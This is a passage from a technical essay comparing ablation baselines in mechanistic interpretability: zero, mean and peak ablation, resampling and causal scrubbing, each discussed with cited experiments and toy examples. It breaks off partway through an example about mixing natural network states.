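Training can also expose a network to zeroed activations. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. The usual version does little to justify zeroing a whole head, because it drops entries independently. At a rate of 10%, the chance that all 768 entries of an output are zeroed together is 1 in 10⁷⁶⁸. Some variants drop entire heads, which does train the network to work with heads missing, but a circuit test can remove many more heads than training did. A network with 144 heads and a dropout rate of 10% would lose about 14 in a typical training step, while testing a 26-head circuit by zeroing the heads outside it would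 remove 118.

Such training also makes the network use some of its capacity for backups. Developers of recent large language models mostly train without dropout, so a researcher who wanted zero to be a value the model was trained to handle would usually have to retrain it. The researcher would then face Li and Janson's objection to studying a changed network.

### Zeros in automated circuit discovery

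Zero sometimes did better than other baselines in one well-known set of experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits without human guidance. It starts at the network's output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection, it substitutes a replacement value and measures how much further the output moves from the original. If the increase is below a threshold, it deletes the connection, and the connections that remain form the circuit.

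Conmy and colleagues usually took replacement values from a run on a corrupted input that lacked the behaviour under study, but they also tried zeros. They compared the results with known circuits. In the table, a score of 1 means that the algorithm perfectly separated the circuit's connections from all others, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
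| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Proportions (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Zeros did worse in the first three rows, which concern trained language models. One of these is the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Zeros recovered the circuit perfectly in the last two rows, where the networks are tiny transformers that a compiler, Tracr, built directly from a written program.

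Two features of the compiled networks probably explain this result. The compiler gives each component only what the program requires, so zero is likely to be a genuine off state. The networks were also never trained, so zero cannot fall outside a training distribution. Corrupted activations, by contrast, can miss components that the program needs. If a component produces the same output on the original and corrupted inputs, swapping one output for the other changes nothing, so the algorithm deletes the component. Conmy and colleagues had this problem with components that depend only on a token's position, and had to randomise the position information in the corrupted runs to recover them.

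Zeros also did better on one trained network, a two-layer model that completes repeated sequences, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues judged the circuits here by their performance rather than by comparison with a known circuit. Loss was generally lower with zeros, both for ACDC and for two other search methods. This surprised them because they expected zeros to be more destructive. They tentatively suggest that some components work against the right answer and that zeros disrupt those components more. Deleting them can raise the score without making the circuit a better account of the network. The same explanation fits Oskin's circuits, which looked ten times as self-sufficient with zeros as with resampled values.

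*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model retained about 70% of its accuracy when all heads except one control group were zeroed. But zeroing that group alone reduced accuracy by only about 6%, so the group seemed both nearly sufficient for the task and almost unnecessary. The paper explains this as either redundancy in the network or interference from the zeroed heads.

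Conmy and colleagues also ran a control that weakens the case for zeros on the repetition task. They scrambled the network's weights, which should leave no circuit to find, and repeated the searches. The loss was again lower with zeros. With zeros, both of the other search methods could still improve their scores on the scrambled network. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

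## The component's average activation as the baseline

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs, and so compares the component with its own typical state. Zeroing removes that average too. The usual reason for preferring mean ablation, given by García-Carrasco and colleagues, is that the component still outputs whatever the reference inputs have in common, so the intervention is less likely than zeroing to push later components into unfamiliar states.

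### Level and variation

We can write a component's activation on an input x as

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is its average over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is its deviation from that average. Since mean ablation removes only δ(x), it addresses a narrower question than zero ablation: what does the component's variation across the reference inputs contribute?

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing this head could wreck the network even though its output carries no information about the input, whereas mean ablation would change nothing. In the paper's own model, fixing the first-layer heads at their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs hardly depend on the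 input and that the heads are comparatively less useful. Neither conclusion follows, because the heads may vary a good deal in ways that later layers ignore, and the constant they add may be indispensable.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive a way to measure the two parts separately. They study features in sparse dictionaries and estimate the effect of an ablation by multiplying the change in the feature by the output's sensitivity to it. Zeroing changes the activation a by −a. If g is the sensitivity on a given input, the average estimated effect is

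average of (−a × g) = −(average a × average g) − covariance of a and g

The first term comes from the feature's level. The covariance term depends on whether the feature is more active on inputs where the output is more sensitive to it. Replacing the feature with its average over the same inputs removes the first term and leaves the covariance term unchanged.

In one of their examples, a is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is a²/4, so the sensitivity is 0 or 1. Both terms equal −½, so the estimated effect is −1 for zeroing and −½ for mean ablation. The true average changes are half as large, −½ and −¼, because a straight-line estimate overestimates the change on this curve. For both the estimated and true effects, half the effect of zeroing comes from the feature's level.

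Guo and colleagues estimated both terms for features relevant to a range of tasks. The covariance term was larger in 52% of cases in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, for which they had only 23 cases. Neither term is usually small enough to ignore, so the zero and mean baselines often measure substantially different things, even for sparse features.

### Whether the average is a typical value

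*Beyond Importance* describes mean ablation as avoiding distributional shock by construction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says only that it reduces the risk of unusual activations. The toy example supports the more cautious claim. The component never takes its mean value of 5, and setting it to 5 causes damage of 1 under the squared readout, even though the component's variation contributes nothing to that readout. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a similar objection to mean ablation when it argued for resampling.

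Averaging vectors can also shrink the signal. Suppose a head writes a different vector for each of 100 equally common names, and the vectors are all equally long and at right angles to one another. Their average is only a tenth as long as any of them. Later layers then receive a weak mixture of all 100 names, which resembles the signal for an absent name more than the signal for a typical one.

In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed using a component's most common value instead of its average in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Their method, peak ablation, divides a neuron's range into narrow bins and replaces its activation with the midpoint of the bin containing the most values. They hypothesize that a neuron stays at a default value until the input contains something it responds to. The neurons they studied are the individual entries of a head's output before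 the layer mixes its heads together. Most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, but a minority do not, and some have two peaks, neither of them at zero.

They ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models, increasing the share by 10 percentage points at a time. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in hidden words, and ViT classifies images. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with half the neurons ablated:

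| Model | Unmodified | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT-base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peaks did best in the three language models, but the margins were small, and in some models the results varied by several points between random selections of neurons. With 90% of neurons ablated, peaks still led narrowly in OPT and Mistral. In RoBERTa they fell behind, at 6.4% against 10.5% for means and 11.2% for zeros. The resampling column is weak evidence about ordinary resample ablation, because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels instead of real inputs.

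The toy example shows why neither method can always do less damage than the other. The values 4 and 6 tie for the peak, and replacing the activation with either does no damage under the squared readout. Under the copy readout, either value causes damage of 2, compared with 1 for the mean.

The peaks of different neurons may also never occur together. Suppose two neurons take the values (0, 5) on 30% of tokens, (0, 7) on another 30% and (3, 0) on the remaining 40%. Each neuron's most common value is 0, but they are never both 0. Peaks also fail the recoding test in a case where means pass. A programmer can mix a head's neurons with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next matrix without changing what the network computes. Mixing the original means gives the means of the mixed neurons, but mixing the original peaks generally does not give the peaks of the mixed neurons.

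Later in 2024, Li and Janson fitted the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component, rather than using a typical value. For the median component on the indirect-object task, this constant did only 33% as much damage as the mean. The average can therefore be a poor substitute for a component even when it is close to the component's usual range.

### Separate averages for positions and templates

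A component's activation can depend heavily on the token's position in the text. In LLaMA2-7B, one entry of the residual stream averages about 2,557 at the first token. If it is close to zero at the other 999 tokens of a text, its average over all positions is about 2.6. Setting the entry to 2.6 at every position would nearly erase the value at the first token and give every other token an entry 13 times the median size, so using the average would lead to the same kinds of problems as using zero.

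Researchers can avoid this by computing a separate average for each position, which makes μ depend on position t. This works well if a position plays the same role in every prompt, as in indirect-object prompts built from one template, where the same position always holds the first name. But in a collection of mathematics problems, the fortieth token could be part of an equation or the middle of a word, so its average mixes unrelated states.

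Averaging within each template changes what the ablation removes. Suppose the toy component is 4 on every prompt from one template and 6 on every prompt from another. A single average replaces both values with 5. Separate averages replace 4 with 4 and 6 with 6, so the ablation does nothing under either readout. The researcher has chosen to preserve the component's distinction between the templates. If we divide the inputs more and more finely, each group eventually contains one prompt, and its average is the original activation. Ablation with template averages is already partial by Li and Janson's definition, because the replacement depends on the input.

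The choice of grouping determines which variation the intervention removes. Replacing an activation with its average over all inputs removes differences both between and within groups, while replacing it with its group's average removes only the differences within groups.

### Which inputs to average over

A component's average activation depends on which inputs the experimenter averages over, although calling it the component's own average suggests that the component alone determines it. Common choices are a sample of general text, the task prompts, or corrupted task prompts that lack the feature under study.

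Suppose a head outputs 6 when a name has occurred before and 0 otherwise, and adds half its output to the logit difference on the indirect-object task. Every task prompt repeats a name, so the head always outputs 6 and contributes 3. Corrupted prompts use three different names. Suppose also that a tenth of the relevant positions in general text contain a repeated name.

| Inputs averaged over | Mean output | Change in logit difference when ablated |
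|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | 6 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0 | −3 |
| General text | 0.6 | −2.7 |

A researcher who averages over task prompts would conclude that the head plays no part in the task, while one who averages over corrupted prompts would conclude that it contributes most of a typical logit difference of 3.56. Both measurements are correct, because the head responds to the repetition that all task prompts share but does not help the network tell one task prompt from another. Wang and colleagues averaged over corrupted prompts for this reason.

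In practice, the choice between averages may matter for only a few components. Li and Janson tested both on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the task average and 31.7% as much as the corrupted average. The component rankings from the two averages also correlated about equally with the ranking from paired-prompt ablation (0.825 and 0.833). Despite these similar summary figures, the two averages could still give very different results for the few heads that detect repeated names, which researchers studying this task care about most.

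Guo and colleagues' results show that a task average can also be too broad. They replaced each feature with its average over the task, then looked at groups of prompts with the same answer and length. The level term would have disappeared if the task average matched the group averages, but it was at least as large as the covariance term in 48% of cases in GPT-2, 58% in Gemma-2-2B, 61% in Gemma-2-9B and 78% in Llama. Which average removes only the variation therefore depends on which prompts are treated as one group.

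The choice of baseline also affects circuit tests, which replace activations outside the circuit with their averages. A published circuit for recalling facts about athletes fails when resampled values replace the averages.

### When means fail to separate groups of heads

The September 2025 study of reasoning heads, which defended zero ablation as a test of complete removal, gave a practical reason for not using means. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, it compared five heads associated with reasoning training with five heads from the base model's circuit, replacing their activations with averages for each position. Ablating either group lowered the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50. The study found such mean ablations poor at distinguishing groups of heads, so it used zeros for its main experiments.

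One explanation is that the mean activations still contained the important signal. If a reasoning head's output keeps the rest of the network working step by step, that output may be much the same throughout every mathematics problem. Its average over those problems would then preserve the signal that zeroing removes.

Alternatively, zeroing may create a difference between the groups that has little to do with reasoning. Zeroing a group can do more damage just because its average output is large, and the difference would then reflect the size of the groups' average outputs.

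The pilot does not show which of these explanations is correct. Both groups lost ten points, so using the means had a measurable effect, and the two groups may matter equally. Or the averages may have been poor baselines. According to the study, its prompts differed widely in length, content and stage of reasoning, so a position-by-position average could have disrupted both groups in the same way.

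Its zero-ablation results on another model, Qwen3-8B, should also be read with caution. With the model's thinking mode off, zeroing 5 to 10 heads raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36.6%. Halving the same heads' outputs lowered the score to 20%. If zeroing simply removed a harmful contribution, halving that contribution should have helped a little. The competition has 30 problems, so these changes amount to two or three problems and could be noise.

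A language experiment shows another way a separation can shrink. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for entries of the residual stream that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated the top 1% of entries for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and measured the average fall in accuracy on new sentences.

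| Replacement | Selected entries | Random entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 7.61% | 1.68% | 5.93 |
| Means | 7.88% | 5.82% | 2.06 |

Ablating the selected entries did about as much harm with means as with zeros. The gap between selected and random entries shrank because replacing random entries with means did more harm than replacing them with zeros. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the mean as an average over all entries in all layers, which appears to give a single number shared by all entries instead of each entry's own average. In five of the models this number was almost zero, so the two methods were nearly identical. Most of the extra harm must therefore have come from GPT2-XL and Gemma, where writing the same number into unrelated entries could push many of them away from their usual values.

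A more informative test of the reasoning heads would compare two averages, one from prompts where the model reasons step by step and one from matched prompts where it answers directly. If the first average preserves performance and the second harms it only when substituted into the reasoning heads, those heads carry a steady reasoning signal that ordinary mean ablation misses. If the two averages have similar effects but zero ablation still affects the reasoning heads differently from other heads, that difference more likely comes from removing constants unrelated to reasoning.

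## Resampling from the task or training distribution

Resample ablation always inserts a value that the component has produced on some input, unlike the average of 5 in the toy example. Researchers in both neural networks and the statistics of causation have defended this baseline.

Not all papers use the name the same way. Li and Subramani apply it to replacing an activation with one from the prompt's own corrupted counterpart, which is paired-prompt ablation. The arguments below concern a random draw, which contains no information about the original input.

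### The causal scrubbing algorithm

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed an algorithm for testing a hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. The hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a diagram of the simpler steps it supposedly carries out, and a map from each step to a component of the network.

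For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, several swaps should leave the output unchanged when the network runs on (5, 6, 7). A researcher can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 there too. C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers fed into A, since A supposedly uses only the first.

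Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can at once:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on that component's step. Repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into the component.
3. For everything else, draw an input from the whole dataset.
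4. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and record the loss.

After many runs, the average loss should match the intact network's if the hypothesis is right. (Chan and colleagues prove that the resulting inputs follow the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with the hypothesis.) They usually report the result as a share:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

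The shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's outputs with the correct answers at random. A perfect hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, though the share can exceed 100% or fall below zero. When the test's designers applied it to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, their general account held up well, but some of their detailed claims about how the network represents information held up only partly.

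Resample ablation of a single component is the special case in which the hypothesis is only that this component's output is irrelevant.

### What it means for a component not to matter

Chan and colleagues base their choice of resampling on the claim that an ablation is meant to test. If "this component doesn't matter" meant that later layers never use its activation, a researcher could test the claim by replacing the activation with an enormous number. That would break almost any network, so people must mean something weaker. Chan and colleagues suggest they mean that the behaviour may depend on the component's usual distribution of values, but not on which value goes with which input.

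Let *a* be the component's activation and *s* everything else that later layers receive. In the intact network, the two follow a joint distribution p(*a*, *s*). Resampling replaces it with p(*a*)p(*s*), which keeps the distribution of each but makes them independent. In the toy example, resampling doesn't change the squared readout's output, which is 1 for every ordinary value it receives.

Their first objection to zeros and means is that both take the network off-distribution in an unprincipled way. LLaMA2-7B collapsed when researchers zeroed its massive activations, which supports the off-distribution claim for zeros, and the toy example supports it for means. But resampling guarantees an ordinary value only for the component itself. Later layers still receive a mix of signals from two inputs, and that combination may never occur in normal use.

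They also argue that setting a component to zero or to its mean has unpredictable effects on performance. Suppose a component is irrelevant at all its ordinary values, but the output rises by 1 when the component is at its mean, a value that never occurred in training. Mean ablation then increases the error to 3 when the network's guess is 2 too high, and reduces it to 1 when the guess is 2 too low. Resampling leaves the error at 2 in both cases.

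This protection depends on the component being irrelevant. Suppose instead that it adds 1 to the output on half of all inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half, and that the network's output is 2 too high on the first half. On those inputs, resampling the component's value leaves the error at 2 half the time and reduces it to 0 the other half, so the average error falls from 2 to 1. Resampling can therefore also improve performance by disabling something the network uses.

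Chan and colleagues also object that replacing a component's output with zero or its mean removes the output's variation. They describe a three-module network trained with dropout. It normally uses modules 1 and 2, but if dropout switches off module 2, module 3 takes over and performance barely falls. If module 2's mean output is zero, both zero and mean ablation activate module 3, and module 2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives module 2 an ordinary but wrong value, so module 3 stays off and performance drops significantly.

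Chan and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but backups do occur in language models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the indirect-object circuit includes heads that copy names when the heads that usually do so are ablated. The example still does not show that the zero-ablation result is wrong. Zero ablation shows that the network can work without module 2, which an engineer may want to know. Resampling instead tests whether the network uses module 2 when it is present.

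### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) arrived at almost the same intervention in *Quantifying causal influences*, which measures the strength of a single arrow in a causal graph. They treat the arrow from X to Y as a wire and cut it. Y still needs an input, for the same reason that a transformer's later blocks do. They feed it random values from X's own distribution, P(X), because this is the only distribution that someone with access to the wire alone could observe. Matching the values to the state of other variables would require information from elsewhere in the system.

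In their vaccine example, older people are more likely to request the vaccine, and it is more likely to fail for them. Cutting the arrow from "decides to get vaccinated" to "becomes infected" corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. The strength of the arrow measures how much this changes the pattern of infections.

If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, the distribution after the cut is

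P_cut(x, y, z) = P(x, z) × Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

where the sum runs over all values x′ that the open end might receive. The strength is the relative entropy between the original distribution and this one:

strength = average of log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ]

The average runs over the values that occur in the uncut system, and the result is in bits. Janzing and colleagues show that it satisfies five postulates:

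- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without them is still consistent with the data.
- If X → Y is the whole diagram, the strength equals the mutual information between X and Y, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other.
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are jointly distributed.
- The strength is at least as large as the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
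- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

In the toy example, the arrow into the copy readout has a strength of 1 bit, because the output reveals which of two equally likely values the component had. The arrow into the squared readout has a strength of 0, because the output never varies. Resample ablation also separates the two, doing damage of 2 to the copy readout and 0 to the squared readout. Zero ablation does far more damage to the squared readout, so it does not measure strength in this sense.

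The argument here depends mostly on the mutual-information postulate. Janzing and colleagues also discuss an alternative, channel capacity, which is the largest amount of information that X could send to Y under any distribution of X, including values that rarely or never occur. For the squared readout it is at least 1 bit, since alternating X between 0 and 4 would move the output between 25 and 1. They describe mutual information as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information because it reflects the changes in X that people frequently observe, and because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. The second reason matters little for a neural network, where an experimenter can set an activation to any value and observe the result.

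Janzing and colleagues expect the right measure to depend on its purpose, and they do not say that measures violating their postulates are inappropriate. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing each causal measure with an easily interpretable question that it answers. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) adds that arrow strength satisfies all the postulates but is not an analysis of contributions. Janzing and colleagues' argument therefore privileges resampling only for certain questions. Resampling is the right baseline for asking how much a component's actual variation affects the output, but not for an engineer guarding against a fault, who is asking about potential influence.

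### One draw or many

When researchers ablate several components, they can copy all the activations from one random input or draw a separate input for each component. Janzing and colleagues show that this choice can determine the result. Let X and Z be copies of the same random bit, and let Y be 1 only if they differ, so that Y is always 0. Suppose someone cuts the causal arrows from X and Z to Y and gives Y replacement values instead. If both values come from a single draw, they still match and Y stays 0. If they come from separate draws, they differ half the time, and the measured causal strength of the two arrows together is 1 bit.

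Janzing and colleagues make an independent draw for each arrow they cut. With a single shared draw, the pair of arrows would have zero strength even though each arrow alone has a strength of 1 bit, which would violate their last postulate. Their rule also differs from ordinary resample ablation when several later components read from the same head. Ablation sends the same copied activation to all of them, while cutting each arrow would require an independent draw for each component.

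As a compromise, Chan and colleagues by default use the same draw for all irrelevant inputs to a component and separate draws for different components. They regard all the options as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Separate draws test a more specific hypothesis because they allow more swaps. But they also make resampling depend on how a researcher divides the network into components, since one may treat an attention layer as a single component and another may treat it as 12 heads. Changing the units of an activation does not affect resampling.

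Neither approach detects every kind of redundancy when researchers ablate one component at a time. Janzing and colleagues describe a decoder that takes a majority vote over several copies of one bit. With three copies, replacing any one never changes the outcome, so each arrow has zero strength, but cutting all three destroys the whole bit of information. Resampling revealed the hidden dependence in the three-module network, but here it must disrupt at least two copies to do so.

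### A random draw can point to a wrong answer

Resampling an activation removes information about the current input but also adds information about another one. If the other input has a different answer, the copied activation can push the network towards that answer.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, encountered this in language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts list labeled sentences, with one label for complaints and another for compliments, for example, and end with a sentence for the model to label. They kept a proposed circuit and ablated the other heads. When the labels were ordinary words, the log-probability margin between the right and wrong labels was 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower with resampling than with mean ablation. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds.) When the labels were symbols, the two methods did not show this gap. Gao and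 Gao point out that half of all random draws come from prompts with the other answer. These draws lower the margin only if the ablated heads carry evidence about the answer, which they do for words but not for symbols.

That explanation is incomplete, because the other half of the draws push towards the right answer. If the margin depended linearly on the ablated activations, and the means came from the same prompts as the draws, the two methods would give the same average margin. The extra harm must therefore involve nonlinear processing in later layers.

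The performance measure can create a similar gap even in a linear network. Suppose the circuit contributes 1 to the margin and the components outside it contribute 3 towards whichever answer is right. The intact margin is 4. Mean ablation sets the outside contribution to 0 and leaves a margin of 1, so the network is always right. Resampling produces a margin of 4 half the time and −2 the other half. The average margin is still 1, but accuracy is only 50%, and the average log loss is 1.07, compared with 0.31 under mean ablation.

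A defender of resampling can reply that a misleading draw is a sensitive test, because the outside components' activations on other inputs could not mislead the network if those components carried no relevant information. This is a good reply if we want to know whether the components carry any such information, but a weaker one if we want to know how much performance depends on them, because the measured damage includes the effect of misleading the network, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

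The size of this effect varies. Zhang and colleagues scored the 26-head indirect-object circuit on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. It scored 0.956 with mean activations and 0.644 with activations from random prompts containing three unrelated names. But one of the circuits ACDC found for completing Python documentation scored higher with resampling (0.918) than with means (0.729).

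### Effects that cancel

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so it can accept a false hypothesis if the swaps help on some inputs and harm on others. For example, suppose a network should output 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match, but it just repeats the first bit. If the hypothesis is that the network uses only the second bit, scrubbing draws the first bit at random, which corrects the output on some inputs and makes it wrong on others.

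| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Error, intact | Average error, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

This network performs no better than chance, but the same thing can happen in one that has learned something. Suppose a network adds up three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2. Its error is always 2, compared with about 6 for randomly matched answers. Someone wrongly proposes that it ignores the final number. When scrubbing redraws that number, half the draws leave it unchanged and the error stays at 2. A quarter change 1 to −1, which cancels the extra 2 and reduces the error to 0. The remaining quarter change −1 to 1 and increase the error to 4, so the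 average is still 2.

Comparing errors input by input shows that both hypotheses are false. The average size of the change is 0.5 in the two-bit network and 1 in the adding network. Another remedy is to look for the permitted swap that does the most damage, although a single extreme case is a poorer measure of how wrong the hypothesis is overall.

Chan and colleagues compared averages because explaining why a network performs well may not require explaining its noise. Even a network with random weights produces outputs that a full comparison would have to explain. The online appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of one neuron that encodes two variables, which interfere with each other. Scrubbing moves the resulting errors to different inputs but roughly preserves their average effect on the loss. This defence works for interference with no useful structure, but it does not cover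 the adding network, which uses the final number on every input.

In trained networks, averaging over prompts can also hide rare failures. Zhang and colleagues compared the indirect-object circuit's answers with GPT-2 small's, separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. With resampling, the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%. Resampling appears to reproduce the model's errors better, but there were only two possible answers, so a circuit that makes more mistakes of its own will also match more of the model's.

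### Training text or task prompts

Resampling requires a set of inputs to draw from. Two obvious candidates are the network's training text and the prompts for the task under study. For the indirect-object task, a third option is Wang and colleagues' prompts with three unrelated names.

A simplified version of the task shows what each choice does. Suppose three heads affect the logit difference. The first signals that a name should come next, and the other two contribute only when it is active. The second signals that a name has occurred twice and contributes 2. The third signals whether the repeated name came first or second, and contributes 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if absent. With all three intact, the logit difference is 3. Suppose also that in general text the first and second signals are each active at a tenth of positions, and the two name orders are equally common.

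| Signal resampled | From task prompts | From three-name prompts | From general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name should come next | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |
| A name has occurred twice | 0 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Order of the repeated name | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each entry is an average change in the logit difference. When replacement outputs are drawn from task prompts, a head makes "no contribution" if its output does not help distinguish one task prompt from another. When they are drawn from three-name prompts, a head makes no contribution if its output is the same whether or not a name repeats. When they are drawn from general text, a head makes no contribution only if its output is irrelevant to the task or constant across all kinds of text.

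Resampling from training text requires no task design, and it covers the range of activations that shaped the network's weights. But it also changes signals that have little to do with the question, such as the grammar of the sentence. Resampling from task prompts avoids this but hides everything the prompts have in common. Chan and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher, because the dataset determines which behaviour the hypothesis is meant to explain. For example, some heads continue both exact and approximate repetitions, and the dataset determines whether the explanation has to cover both.

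Janzing and colleagues' argument does not settle the matter either, because feeding the cut wire with samples from P(X) is natural once someone has specified the population in which X has that distribution. In the vaccine example, random redistribution across a country differs from redistribution within one nursing home. Similarly, the values on an attention head's wire would have one distribution on general text and another on indirect-object prompts.

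Gao and Gao found that even a small change in the reference prompts can reverse a result. They gave the model the same sentences with different pairs of labels. In an early test of a 79-head circuit, they took the replacement activations from the same prompt with the other pair of labels. With symbols as labels, the circuit's margin was 0.49 nats above the full model's, which was 0.55. When they took the replacements from prompts with the same pair of labels instead, the circuit still favoured the right answer, but its margin was 0.28 nats below the full model's. They attribute the earlier success to the choice of replacement prompt. It ended with the same sentence as the original prompt, so the copied activations probably still carried information about that sentence's class.

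### Circuits from common and rare words

Makou and colleagues tested how the frequency of input words in the training data affects the circuits that researchers find. They used five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the first five words, and the model has to produce the target. They took the words from one of four frequency bands, or sampled them from all four according to frequency. They used ACDC to find three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, 75 in total. To remove the repetition, they replaced the repeated words with random ones from the same band and copied activations from the resulting prompts.

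Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Across the models, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

These differences had little effect on performance. Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one band to those found in every condition, then measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the connections' own band. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. In a control experiment on six small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, connections specific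 to one rule gave no benefit on the other, which suggests that the method would have detected separate mechanisms.

With resampling, a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on the connections' own band. Makou and colleagues suggest that resampling produced this advantage, because it was at most 1.2 points with zeros and not statistically significant with means. The evidence for this is weak because zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear. With means, the advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, which was larger than with resampling, though not significant.

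The study shows that the copying mechanism hardly depends on how common the copied words are. It does not show that the source of the replacements is unimportant, because the test prompts and the replacements changed together. In every band, the replacements also came from prompts with the same layout but without the repetition. Makou and colleagues did not test replacements drawn from ordinary text, which would also have removed signals common to all the copying prompts.

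## Whether the replacement must be a state the network naturally reaches

Most objections to replacing activations with zeros or means, including the one that motivated causal scrubbing, rely on the reachability requirement. This requirement assumes that an intervention reveals the network's own mechanism only if it leaves the network in a state it could naturally reach. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental assumption of such experiments and notes that researchers often leave it untested.

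The premise has at least three readings:

- The replaced value is natural if the component takes it on some real input.
- The combination is natural if some real input produces that value together with all the activations the experimenter left alone.
- The downstream computation is natural if later layers process the result by a mechanism they also use on real inputs.

Resampling guarantees only a natural value. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a layer computes

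y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network decides by the sign of y. On every real input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. One input produces (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another produces (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The 3 is a natural value, but h₁ and h₂ never differ on real inputs, and their difference is what flipped the decision. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network normally decides by h₂. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, although it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

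The copy and squared readouts could not go wrong in this way because each took only the component as input, whereas a transformer's later blocks take many inputs.

### Mixing two natural states

Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes the set of natural states could have, some swaps must leave it. In the simplest version, the natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r, and each state has two coordinates, which we can think of as two neurons. Take two states on the edge:

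first state = c + (r, 0)

second state = c + (0, r)

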